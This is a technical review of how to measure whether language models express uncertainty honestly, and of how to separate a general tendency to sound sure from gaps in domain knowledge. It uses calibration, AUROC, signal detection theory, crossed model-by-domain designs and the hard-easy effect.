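# Separating domain knowledge from general dispositions when evaluating model honesty about uncertainty

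## What a model knows and how sure it sounds

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to answer questions by producing words one after another. Some of its answers are wrong, and these often read just like the right ones. Research on honesty about uncertainty examines whether a model gives users a usable sign of which answers to doubt. A model that sounds too sure about medicine may have a general habit of sounding too sure, or it may lack medical knowledge. Researchers try to tell these causes apart by testing several models, or several versions of one model, on several subjects.

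A case from January 2026 shows the problem. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect", according to Search Engine Journal, and said that following it could be really dangerous. Google disputed the reporting: it said that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of the summaries are factual. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found that the company also plays down its warnings that such advice may be wrong. (AI Overviews draws on web pages, which can bring in errors of their own. The cleaner case is a model answering from memory.)

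One explanation for an answer like that is a general habit of sounding sure. If so, the model would have sounded just as sure about tax law or the Thirty Years' War, however much it knew about them. Such a habit is a *disposition*, meaning a tendency to sound sure, hedge or decline to answer that holds across subjects and isn't explained by what the model knows about each one.

The other explanation is that the model has a gap in its *domain knowledge* and can't detect it. *Accuracy*, the share of questions in a subject area that the model answers correctly, measures domain knowledge. Undetected gaps do exist. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on 200 medical exam questions, each asked in five styles of prompt. On 77 of the questions, the model Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option all five times. A user who rephrased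 one of those questions to check the answer would have got the same error again.

### Four ways of expressing uncertainty

The most direct way to find out how confident a model is in its answer is to ask it. *Stated confidence* is the probability the model gives, when asked, that its answer is right. It can be expressed in words or in numbers, such as "85%".

*Token-probability confidence* is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to each candidate for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the multiple-choice Spanish examination for medical specialty training. It took the probability of each option number as the first token of the reply, rescaled these to add up to one, and used the largest as the confidence. Longer answers need some kind of average. *Revisiting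 Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the probabilities of all *n* tokens in the response and took the *n*th root. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 then give about 0.62. The weakness of this method is that the 0.3 may reflect doubt about the fact or merely a choice between two ways of phrasing it.

A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probabilities. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". Llama-3-8B, a small open model, stated an average confidence of 97%, but its token probabilities averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.25 that each of four equally likely options would get.

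Most users never ask for a number and instead see *hedging words* such as "probably" or "might". Researchers usually turn these into numbers by having a second model score how decisive the answer sounds, as Tao and colleagues did. This conversion is unreliable. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank probability words in much the same order as people do but give them higher values, so a model acting as judge may rate a hedged answer as more confident than a human reader would.

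Finally, *abstention* means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. It can vary independently of the rest. In the experiment with the missing option, OpenAI's GPT-5 stated the lowest average confidence of the five models (69%), yet it chose "insufficient information" on only 19% of the questions, against 38% for the older GPT-4o. Ranking models by how openly they admit uncertainty therefore gives a different order depending on whether one uses stated confidence or abstention.

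### Calibration and discrimination

*Overconfidence* is mean confidence minus accuracy on a set of questions. A model that averages 90% confidence and gets 70% right is overconfident by 20 points. A negative figure means underconfidence.

*Calibration* is a stricter requirement, since confidence has to agree with accuracy at every level: answers given at 80% should be right 80% of the time, answers given at 50% half the time. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, commonly ten, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

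ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The vertical bars stop errors in opposite directions from cancelling. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on half its questions and 50% on the other half, and gets 70% right in both halves. Its overconfidence is zero, but its ECE is 0.20.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

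Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. Take two models that answer the same ten questions and each get six right.

| | Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 100% | 99% | 39.6 points | 0.396 | 1.0 |

Model A is based on a case in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026). It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user find the four errors. Model B is based on a case in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). Every right answer has a higher confidence score than every wrong one, but a user who takes 99% at face value will believe all ten answers.

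The two faults also differ in how easily they yield to repair. Someone who notices Model B's pattern can relabel every 99% as 0% and end up with a perfect instrument. No relabelling helps with Model A, because there is only one label. (Its token probabilities might still hold something useful that its stated confidence leaves out.)

Real models fall between these extremes. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, abstaining enough to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct answers. AUROC also tends to rise with skill at the task, so comparing models of unequal skill calls for accuracy-corrected measures.

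By these definitions, a single confident error proves little. An honest model that is 95% sure should be wrong one time in twenty. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) counted the errors among answers to which a model gave a probability of 0.90 or more. GPT-6 Luna Decisions was wrong on 26 of 979 such answers (2.66%), and Solar Decide on 110 of 1,017 (10.82%). A perfectly calibrated model should be wrong on at most 10% of these answers, and on fewer if most of its probabilities are well above 0.90. Luna's 26 errors are therefore not evidence of overconfidence by themselves, but Solar Decide's error rate is too high for a calibrated model. The pancreatic cancer advice, taken alone, could have come from either a calibrated model or an overconfident one.

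### What honesty about uncertainty means

In this field, a model is honest about its uncertainty if it conveys its actual chance of being wrong. Lying, by contrast, means asserting something contrary to what the model takes to be true. Testing for lying therefore requires independent evidence of what the model takes to be true, and the MASK benchmark works this way. If all of a model's internal signals favour the wrong diet for a cancer patient, the model is not lying when it recommends that diet.

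Being honest about uncertainty is also different from being right. A model that gets 40% of its answers right and reports 40% confidence is honest but not very useful, while one that gets 95% right and always reports 100% confidence is far more useful but slightly dishonest. Developers have begun to write this distinction into their aims. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the spec around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

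Yona and colleagues use a rival definition, *faithful* uncertainty, which requires a model's words to match its internal state. The model should sound sure when it would give the same answer again and unsure when it might well give another. They count this as a form of honesty, so by their standard a model that is internally certain and wrong has made an "honest mistake". By the standard of actual chance, the model has failed because it sounded nearly certain about something false. The faithful standard is perhaps fairer to the model, but the patient gets the same bad advice either way. The choice of standard also matters for the diagnosis, because the actual-chance standard groups a bad habit of speech with an undetected gap in knowledge, and someone then has to separate them.

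### What each explanation predicts

Testing a model in one subject is not enough to separate its knowledge of that subject from a general tendency to sound certain. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the 500 medical questions intact, GPT-5 got 82.8% right with an average stated confidence of 80.9%. The small open model Mistral-7B got 49.8% right with an average stated confidence of 98.7%. Mistral-7B may sound certain about everything, but because every question was medical, the same figures would also come from a model that judges its own accuracy sensibly in other subjects but lacks the knowledge to do so in medicine.

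Suppose Mistral-7B takes a law exam. If its overconfidence is a general disposition, it should again state about 98% confidence, however little law it knows. If the overconfidence comes from a gap specific to medicine, we can't infer anything about law from the medical result, and the model's stated confidence on the exam should be close to its accuracy unless it also has a gap in law.

The law exam has to be hard for the model, though. If Mistral-7B got 98% of the questions right, both explanations would predict a stated confidence of about 98%, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. Overconfidence in one more subject is also weak evidence for a disposition, because the model might have a separate gap in law. A similar degree of overconfidence in eight or ten subjects where the model makes about as many mistakes would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

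Gaps in knowledge and problems of disposition also need different remedies. Yona and colleagues distinguish expanding what a model knows from improving its awareness of where its knowledge ends, and they argue that most progress on factual accuracy so far has come from expanding knowledge. A model that lacks medical knowledge needs to learn more medicine. If the problem is a general disposition, the remedy is to change how the model expresses confidence. Teaching it more medicine will raise its medical score and so reduce its overconfidence about medicine, but it will sound just as sure about law as before.

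Both remedies usually work through *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A *base model* has been through only the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns just to predict the next token of text. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation. Models that share a base but differ in later training are *variants* of one another. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested one such pair, Google's Gemma-3-27B and its medically tuned variant MedGemma-27B.

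Training can change how a model expresses confidence without adding knowledge. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked a model each question many times, measured how often its answers agreed, and used that agreement to work out the confidence it should have stated. After fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on these targets, ECE fell by 0.57 on new questions from the same subjects and AUROC rose by 0.17, while accuracy hardly changed. Teaching the model to state lower confidence across the board would not have raised AUROC, so the model evidently had some information about its own errors that its stated confidence had not reflected. The method helps little when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as Gemma 2 did, because the targets depend on how often answers agree.

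It is less clear where a disposition to sound sure would come from. Yona and colleagues point to growing evidence that post-training makes models more overconfident. Tao and colleagues found the reverse in the Qwen3 family, where the instruction-tuned variants had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base models at every size. The effect may depend on how the developer trains the model, in which case the claim that instruction tuning causes overconfidence is too broad.

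The third possibility is that both explanations are true of the same model. Suppose a model is overconfident by 30 points in medicine and by 10 points in every other subject where it makes as many errors. If the two effects simply add, the natural reading is that 10 points come from a general disposition and 20 from something specific to medicine, so the model needs both remedies. How much each effect contributes in real models is still mostly unknown. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the research on how models monitor their own knowledge and found no work on whether a single general mechanism lies behind it. The survey cited only early evidence on whether the quality of that monitoring is consistent across subjects, and this evidence suggests that it is not.

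## Theory of designs that cross models with domains

Splitting 30 points of medical overconfidence into 10 general points and 20 medical ones takes a whole table of results. In a *crossed design*, every model or variant answers the same questions in every domain, so the results fill a grid with one row per model and one column per domain. Each cell holds one number, here the overconfidence of model *m* in domain *d*. Statisticians write that number as a sum of four terms:

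overconfidence(m, d) = μ + α(m) + β(d) + γ(m, d)

The first term, μ, is the mean of all the cells. The *model effect* α(m) is how far a model's row average lies above or below μ, and the *domain effect* β(d) is the same difference for a domain's column average. The *interaction* γ(m, d) is what remains of the cell's value after subtracting the other three terms.

A disposition should appear as a large model effect with small interactions. A model that is more overconfident than other models in medicine would also be more overconfident in law, history and chemistry, by about the same amount. If a single model has a gap in its medical knowledge that it can't detect, the interaction between that model and medicine is large. If every model is overconfident in medicine, perhaps because the medical questions are misleading, the domain effect is large. A study with only one model can't distinguish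 the last two cases, because 20 extra points of overconfidence in medicine could come from the model or from the questions.

A habit that all the models share is included in the grand mean μ, along with the effects of anything else they share, such as a hard set of questions. A crossed design can therefore show that one model is more prone to sound sure than another, but it is poor at showing that all the models tend to sound too sure.

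The model effect can also reflect a difference in knowledge alone. Suppose two models both report 85% confidence in every domain, but one gets 80% right everywhere and the other gets 60%. The weaker model's effect is +10 points and the stronger one's is −10, even though they express confidence in exactly the same way and differ only in what they know. Because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, each term in the formula is also a confidence term minus an accuracy term, so the formula can be fitted to confidence and accuracy separately to address this problem. A difference in disposition is then a model effect in confidence that has no counterpart in accuracy.

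### A two-by-two example

The smallest crossed design has two variants and two domains. The numbers below are invented.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, medicine | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Medical fine-tune, medicine | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| *Change in medicine* | +0.07 | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| General model, law | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Medical fine-tune, law | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
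| *Change in law* | +0.07 | −0.02 | +0.09 |

After fine-tuning, the model's confidence rose by 7 points and its medical accuracy rose by 10, so its overconfidence in medicine fell by 3 points. Someone who tested only medicine would conclude that fine-tuning had made the model a little less overconfident, but the drop came from the gain in medical accuracy and not from greater caution.

For the overconfidence column, the formula gives μ = 0.19, model effects of ±0.015, domain effects of ±0.005 and interactions of ±0.03. The interaction is the largest effect, but separate fits to confidence and accuracy show that it comes entirely from accuracy, so it does not mean that the problem is mostly specific to a domain. Confidence has only a model effect, of ±0.035. The fine-tune is therefore more confident by the same amount in both domains, which differ only in how its accuracy changed.

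The general shift is easier to see in law than in medicine, where the fine-tuned model's extra confidence has two possible explanations. Its confidence may have risen with its medical knowledge, or the training may have made it express more confidence about everything. The fine-tuning added no legal knowledge, so if confidence followed knowledge, confidence in law would have stayed at 0.85 or fallen slightly. It rose 7 points, so the cause must extend beyond medicine. The other 2 points of extra overconfidence in law come from lost accuracy, which could be due to forgetting or noise.

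All this assumes that the tuning added no legal knowledge. The accuracy column partly supports this, since legal accuracy did not rise. But medical training text can contain a fair amount about consent and malpractice. A model could improve on those questions and get worse on others, so its overall accuracy would stay flat while its confidence rose justifiably on the questions it had learned to answer. Checking whether confidence also rose on questions where the answer stayed the same would help, as would using a control domain further from medicine. Comparisons of real specialist models with their general versions, covered later, depend on the same assumption.

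Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. They subtract the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated one, which here gives −0.03 − 0.09 = −0.12. This difference is the effect of the added medical knowledge only if we assume *parallel trends*, meaning that without that knowledge, overconfidence in medicine would have changed by the same amount as in law.

### Sensitivity and threshold

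The effects model locates overconfidence in the grid but does not explain what causes it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a mechanism by which a single habit can produce different error rates in different domains. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) sets out the mathematics for an observer who sorts stimuli into two classes. A language model that judges whether medical statements are true or false has the same kind of task.

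Each statement produces some amount of internal evidence, *x*, that it is true. This evidence is noisy, and its values form a bell curve over many true statements and another, further to the left, over false ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*, *d′* ("d-prime"). Sensitivity measures knowledge. When *d′* = 0, the curves coincide and the model can only guess.

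The model also needs a *threshold*, *c*. It answers "true" when *x* is above *c* and "false" otherwise. If zero marks the point midway between the peaks, the chance of accepting a true statement (a hit) and the chance of accepting a false one (a false alarm) are

hit rate = 1 − Φ(c − d′/2)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c + d′/2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. These equations also run backwards. With *z* for the inverse of Φ,

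d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

so two observed percentages are enough to recover both quantities. A model that accepts 84% of true statements and 50% of false ones has a *d′* of about 1 and a *c* of about −0.5. One that accepts 50% of the true and 16% of the false also has a *d′* of about 1, but its *c* is about +0.5. The two know equally much, and the second demands more evidence before it agrees.

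Confidence works through further thresholds of the same kind. Suppose a model sets *c* at zero and calls itself sure whenever *x* is more than a certain distance from zero in either direction. Suppose also that it knows more law than medicine, and that half of the statements in each domain are true. The theory then gives these rates:

| | Medicine (d′ = 1, 69% right) | Law (d′ = 2, 84% right) |
|---|---|---|
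| Distance 1.0: answers called sure | 38% | 52% |
| Distance 1.0: errors among sure answers | 17.8% | 4.4% |
| Distance 0.5: answers called sure | 66% | 76% |
| Distance 0.5: errors among sure answers | 24.1% | 8.8% |

With the threshold at a distance of 1.0, the model's sure answers are wrong four times as often in medicine as in law. The threshold is the same in both domains and only the knowledge differs, but an auditor who counts confident errors would conclude that the model is especially overconfident in medicine. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the error rate in both domains, as a change in disposition should.

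The two explanations are not entirely separate here. Evidence of exactly 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of being right in medicine and an 88% chance in law, because evidence is less reliable where the curves overlap more. A well-designed model would therefore set a higher threshold in medicine. A model that keeps the same threshold everywhere has a general habit of not adjusting, and that habit causes harm in domains where its knowledge is weak. This is one cause of the hard-easy effect, the pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones that the next section discusses.

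Thresholds in real models move easily. Servajean and Servajean gave three models simple two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, and warned in the prompt that one answer would be risky if wrong. In all three tasks, GPT-5's *c* went below −0.6 when the warning applied to one answer and above +0.6 when it applied to the other. The other two models, from DeepSeek and Mistral, also mostly shifted in the sensible direction. A disposition measured under one prompt may therefore differ from the one users encounter under another.

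The same experiment shows that threshold and sensitivity are harder to separate in practice than in theory. In one task, GPT-5's *d′* differed by 41% between the prompt with no warning and one of the prompts with a warning. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar problem when it tested whether sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, changes only the threshold. Across 168,000 answers from three small models, a higher temperature moved the threshold but also raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15. The scoring program missed about 30% of the correct answers, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Researchers who want to change only a model's confidence therefore need to check that their intervention changed nothing else.

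### Allowing for knowledge when measuring discrimination

A model's threshold affects how often it sounds sure. Discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is harder to compare across domains because AUROC, the measure used here, rises with skill. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains this with the extreme case of someone who guesses blindly between two options. Their answers are right only by chance, so no confidence rating could distinguish the right ones. A model that knows little law should therefore have a low AUROC in law even if it makes perfect use of what it knows.

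Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a correction called *meta-d′*. It starts from the observed confidence ratings on right and wrong answers. It then asks what *d′* an ideal observer, one who uses all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need in order to produce ratings like these. The result is in the same units as *d′*, so the two can form a ratio:

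M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the evidence that went into the answer. At 0.7, 30% of that evidence is lost between the answer and the rating. Liu and colleagues interpret values above 1 as a sign that confidence also draws on information that did not contribute to the answer, as when a person notices a slip just after making it.

The correction mostly works, at least in people. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on large human datasets with easy and hard conditions. AUROC was an average of about 2.3 standard deviations higher in the easiest condition than in the hardest. The M-ratio was about 0.2 lower, a slight overcorrection.

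Controlling for skill at the task can also change conclusions about language models. Servajean and Servajean found M-ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models lost some of the evidence behind their answers when they rated their confidence. For GPT-5 and the DeepSeek model, AUROC differed significantly between tasks but the M-ratio did not. The AUROC differences came from skill at the tasks, though they could have been mistaken for differences in self-knowledge. In one comparison, DeepSeek's model classifying sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral's model telling spoken from written sentences, but a lower M-ratio.

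The M-ratio is undefined for most of what people ask chatbots. It requires a *d′* for the original task, which in turn requires two classes of question and a two-way response. A question like "Which drug should this patient take first?" has neither, so there are no hits or false alarms to count. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), which used the M-ratio in an earlier version and then replaced it, explains that treating right and wrong answers as the two classes doesn't help, because *d′* and meta-*d′* then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness. This pins their ratio near 1 whatever the model is like. Servajean and Servajean allow this relabelling but warn that it may break the method's assumptions. Cacioli's objection seems decisive for open-ended answers, since a quantity divided by something close to itself can't measure efficiency. For multiple-choice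 questions, cutting each item down to two options avoids the problem.

The replacement comes from information theory. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, asks how much uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the confidence is known. The unit of uncertainty is *entropy*, written H and measured in bits: 1 bit for a coin flip, 0 for a certainty. The drop in entropy is the *mutual information* between correctness and confidence, and dividing it by the starting entropy gives the share of the uncertainty that confidence removes:

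information ratio = [H(correct) − H(correct, given confidence)] ÷ H(correct)

Dayan works through the calculation for a person who, on 998 trials, judged which way a striped patch was tilted and was right 855 times. Before confidence is taken into account, the entropy of whether an answer was right is 0.593 bits. The person was right on 415 of the 420 high-confidence trials, which leaves 0.093 bits, and on 440 of the 578 low-confidence trials, which leaves 0.793 bits. The weighted average of these is about 0.499 bits, so confidence supplied 0.094 bits of information. The information ratio is 0.094 ÷ 0.593, or about 0.16.

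The information ratio doesn't assume normal distributions or a two-way choice, so it works for open-ended answers. It corrects for the share of answers that are right, but not fully for knowledge. In Dayan's simulations, even an ideal rater's ratio falls as *d′* falls, because a weak performer makes many errors that can't be detected from the evidence. A model with a lower information ratio in law than in medicine may therefore just know less law. Dayan's second version divides by the information an ideal observer of the same skill would have, but it again requires *d′* and a two-way task. No measure in this family yet fully removes the effect of knowledge for open-ended questions.

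These measures also ignore the level of confidence, by design. Model B from the first section, whose confidence was always 99% or 100%, has an information ratio of 1. To measure a model's tendency to sound sure, researchers need the effects model or a threshold.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

The search for a general disposition relies on interactions between models and domains being small, but an interaction can appear or vanish depending on the choice of scale. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) raised this problem for psychology experiments that measure the probability of a response. Loftus argued that these probabilities are interesting only for what they reveal about some underlying quantity, and that the conclusions depend on how probability maps onto that quantity.

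In the threshold table above, for example, a single uniform change, lowering the distance from 1.0 to 0.5, raised the rate of confident errors by about 6 percentage points in medicine and about 4 in law. The increase was larger for medicine in percentage points but larger for law in proportional terms, since the error rate rose by a third in medicine and doubled in law. Neither interaction reflects anything specific to a domain.

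In the two-by-two example, whether the fine-tune reduces medical overconfidence depends on the scale. The main alternative to probability is *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If overconfidence is measured as the log-odds of mean confidence minus the log-odds of accuracy, the fine-tune raises medical overconfidence by 0.23, whereas on the probability scale it lowers it by 0.03. Mean confidence rises from 0.85 to 0.92, which doubles the stated odds of being right from 5.7:1 to 11.5:1, while the actual odds in medicine improve only from 1.9:1 to 3:1. On both scales, the change is worse for law, where log-odds overconfidence rises by 0.80.

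Probability is the natural scale for measuring how often a confident answer will mislead a patient. Log-odds are closer to the mechanism, since in the signal detection model the log-odds of a statement being true increase linearly with the evidence. Probabilities are also capped at 100%. Mistral-7B's stated confidence on medical questions averages 98.7%, so it cannot rise by 7 points, and a training method that raised confidence alike in every domain would seem to have had little effect on medicine.

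Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, call such interactions "removable" and list binary outcomes, which include right-or-wrong answers, among the situations where the problem arises. An interaction is safe to interpret only if additive effects on the underlying quantity could not have produced the pattern, however the scale transforms them. *Buy three but get only two* adds that in two-by-two designs the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable. In the invented example that is the domain effect of 0.005, so the result doesn't show that overconfidence is greater in law.

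The economists' version of the method has the same weakness. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), parallel trends that hold in the original units will generally not hold in logarithms, and vice versa. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that the assumption holds under every order-preserving change of scale only if a similar condition holds for the entire distribution of outcomes, not just the average, which is demanding. The comparison of confidence is much safer when both domains start at the same level of confidence, as in the invented example, because equal starting points and equal end points stay equal on any scale.

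### Few errors and nested questions

A more ordinary problem is having too few questions per cell. If each domain in the two-by-two example has 200 questions, the difference-in-differences of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.065, counting only sampling error in accuracy and treating the four cells as independent. The effect then falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, even though it looks very large in the table. With 1,000 questions per domain, the standard error is about 0.03 and the effect is clearly significant.

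Discrimination needs even more data, because it depends on wrong answers and a strong model gives few of them. At 95% accuracy, 200 questions yield ten errors. In Rahnev's human data, scores from two halves of the same session correlated at 0.86 on average when each half had 100 trials, but at only 0.42 with 50. Signal detection estimates can also fail, because a model that never accepts a false statement has a false-alarm rate of 0 and an infinite *d′*. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* used the usual correction, which adds half an answer to each count and one to each total. Even so, its estimates of Mistral-7B's sensitivity ranged from 1.68 to 2.15 with confidence bins of equal width, some of which were nearly empty, and from 1.45 to 1.59 with bins that held equal numbers of answers.

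The information ratio has its own small-sample bias because a finite set of answers always shows some link between confidence and correctness by chance. Researchers can estimate this bias by shuffling the confidence scores among the answers many times, recalculating the ratio after each shuffle, and averaging the results. They can then subtract that average from the original ratio.

Questions, finally, are *nested* in domains. A question about insulin appears in the medicine column and nowhere else, so any difference between medicine and law mixes the subject with the difficulty of the particular questions someone chose. Comparisons between models are on firmer ground, because every model faces the same insulin question. A *mixed-effects regression* makes use of this. For each answer, it takes the stated confidence and subtracts 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The average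 of these gaps is the overconfidence. For question *i* in domain *d*,

gap(i, m) = μ + α(m) + β(d) + γ(m, d) + q(i) + e(i, m)

The first four terms are those of the effects model. The new term q(i) stands for whatever makes a question trickier or easier for all the models together, and e(i, m) is noise. The regression treats the q(i) as random draws from a bell curve, so it estimates how widely they spread. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistics language R, the formula is

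gap ~ model * domain + (1 | question)

where the asterisk asks for both main effects and their interaction. With ten or more domains, it makes sense to treat the domains as a sample from a larger population of subjects:

gap ~ model + (1 | domain) + (1 | model:domain) + (1 | domain:question)

Models differ in disposition to the extent that their model effects are large compared with the spread of the model:domain term. This version also pulls the estimates for sparse cells towards zero, which protects against reading too much into a cell with only ten errors.

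*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared the accuracy of six small models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With a term for subject alone, the standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157, about the same as if they had answered different questions. Adding the question term cut it to 0.0130. Making many comparisons at once was a bigger problem than precision. Five of the 15 pairs of models seemed to differ significantly, but only three still did after a correction for the number of tests.

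That regression has no model:domain term, so it can rank models but cannot test whether the ranking holds from one subject to the next. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) includes this term, for a different outcome. It fits one regression without domains and another with domains and their interaction with the models, then checks which describes the data better. Such a test needs the individual answers. *DEPART* (2026) points out, for a grid of models, benchmarks and languages, that the highest-order interaction cannot be distinguished from noise when each cell has a single observation. A published leaderboard with one score per model and domain has the same limitation, unless the error of each score is also known.

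A logistic version moves the analysis to the log-odds scale:

log-odds(right) = log-odds(stated confidence) − [μ + α(m) + β(d) + γ(m, d) + q(i)]

The terms in brackets now measure how far the actual odds of being right fall short of the stated odds. Stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to cap it at, for example, 99%, and should check that the results don't depend on the cap. Running the analysis on both scales shows which interactions depend on the choice of scale.

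Neither version can account for questions that are harder for one model than for another, because q(i) covers only the difficulty that all the models share. If the medical questions happen to fall in gaps in one model's knowledge, the extra overconfidence goes into γ(m, d), where it can't be distinguished from a habit of sounding too sure about medicine.

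## Experiments that change the difficulty of the questions

The difficulty of the questions changes overconfidence by itself, even when a model's way of expressing confidence stays the same. Suppose a model follows this invented rule in every domain:

confidence = 0.40 + 0.5 × accuracy

| Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | +0.30 |

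The model's rule and disposition are the same in every row. But if the rows were exams in law, medicine and chemistry, an auditor would conclude that the model was slightly underconfident about law and far too confident about chemistry. Similarly, when a leaderboard introduces harder questions, every model that follows such a rule seems to become more overconfident.

Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect*, and it appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. In the invented rule, the 0.40 sets the general level of confidence and the 0.5 sets how closely confidence follows accuracy. Models can differ in either number, and a single overconfidence score mixes both with the difficulty of the test. Researchers can separate the two numbers only by varying the difficulty.

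### The hard-easy effect in people

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the effect in 1977 in people answering general-knowledge questions. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) gives a typical example, which asks whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. Participants choose an answer and then say how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found overconfidence on sets of questions where people got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfidence on easier sets.

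Researchers have since argued about whether this effect reveals anything about the mind. Part of it comes from the limits of the scale. Someone who gets everything right can't be overconfident, and someone who is guessing can't report less than 50%, so random errors in reporting pull confidence towards the middle. Luck also contributes, because a lucky set of questions raises the accuracy score and lowers the overconfidence score by the same amount. Even without these two problems, confidence would vary less than accuracy because the two are only loosely related.

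Juslin and colleagues estimated how much of the effect these problems explain. In 17 sets of data from their own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy. Correcting for the ends of the scale alone reduced this to 0.41. To remove the effect of luck, they measured accuracy on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half. This correction alone reduced the figure to 0.42. With both corrections it was 0.20, too small to distinguish from zero. They warned that errors in the two corrections could add up.

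The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. Someone who knows that New York has colder winters than Rome may wrongly infer that New York is further north. Quiz writers like questions of this kind, where a usually sensible inference fails. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 samples of hand-picked questions with 35 samples drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the hand-picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so people were overconfident by 9 points on the hand-picked questions and by 1 point on the random ones. The builders of many language model benchmarks go further than quiz writers and keep the questions that models get wrong.

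Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, showed how little the mere presence of the effect proves. Because overconfidence contains accuracy,

covariance(accuracy, overconfidence) = covariance(accuracy, confidence) − variance(accuracy)

Dividing by the variance of accuracy turns this into a statement about slopes:

slope of overconfidence = slope of confidence − 1

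A hard-easy effect therefore appears whenever confidence rises by less than one point for each point of accuracy. If a judge's confidence has nothing to do with the questions, overconfidence falls by one point for each point of accuracy, a slope of −1. Even a perfectly calibrated judge shows the effect, because test scores vary by chance. Suppose someone is 75% sure of every answer and has exactly a 75% chance of being right each time. They might get 17 of 20 questions right on one test and look underconfident by 10 points, then get 13 of 20 right on the next and look overconfident by 10.

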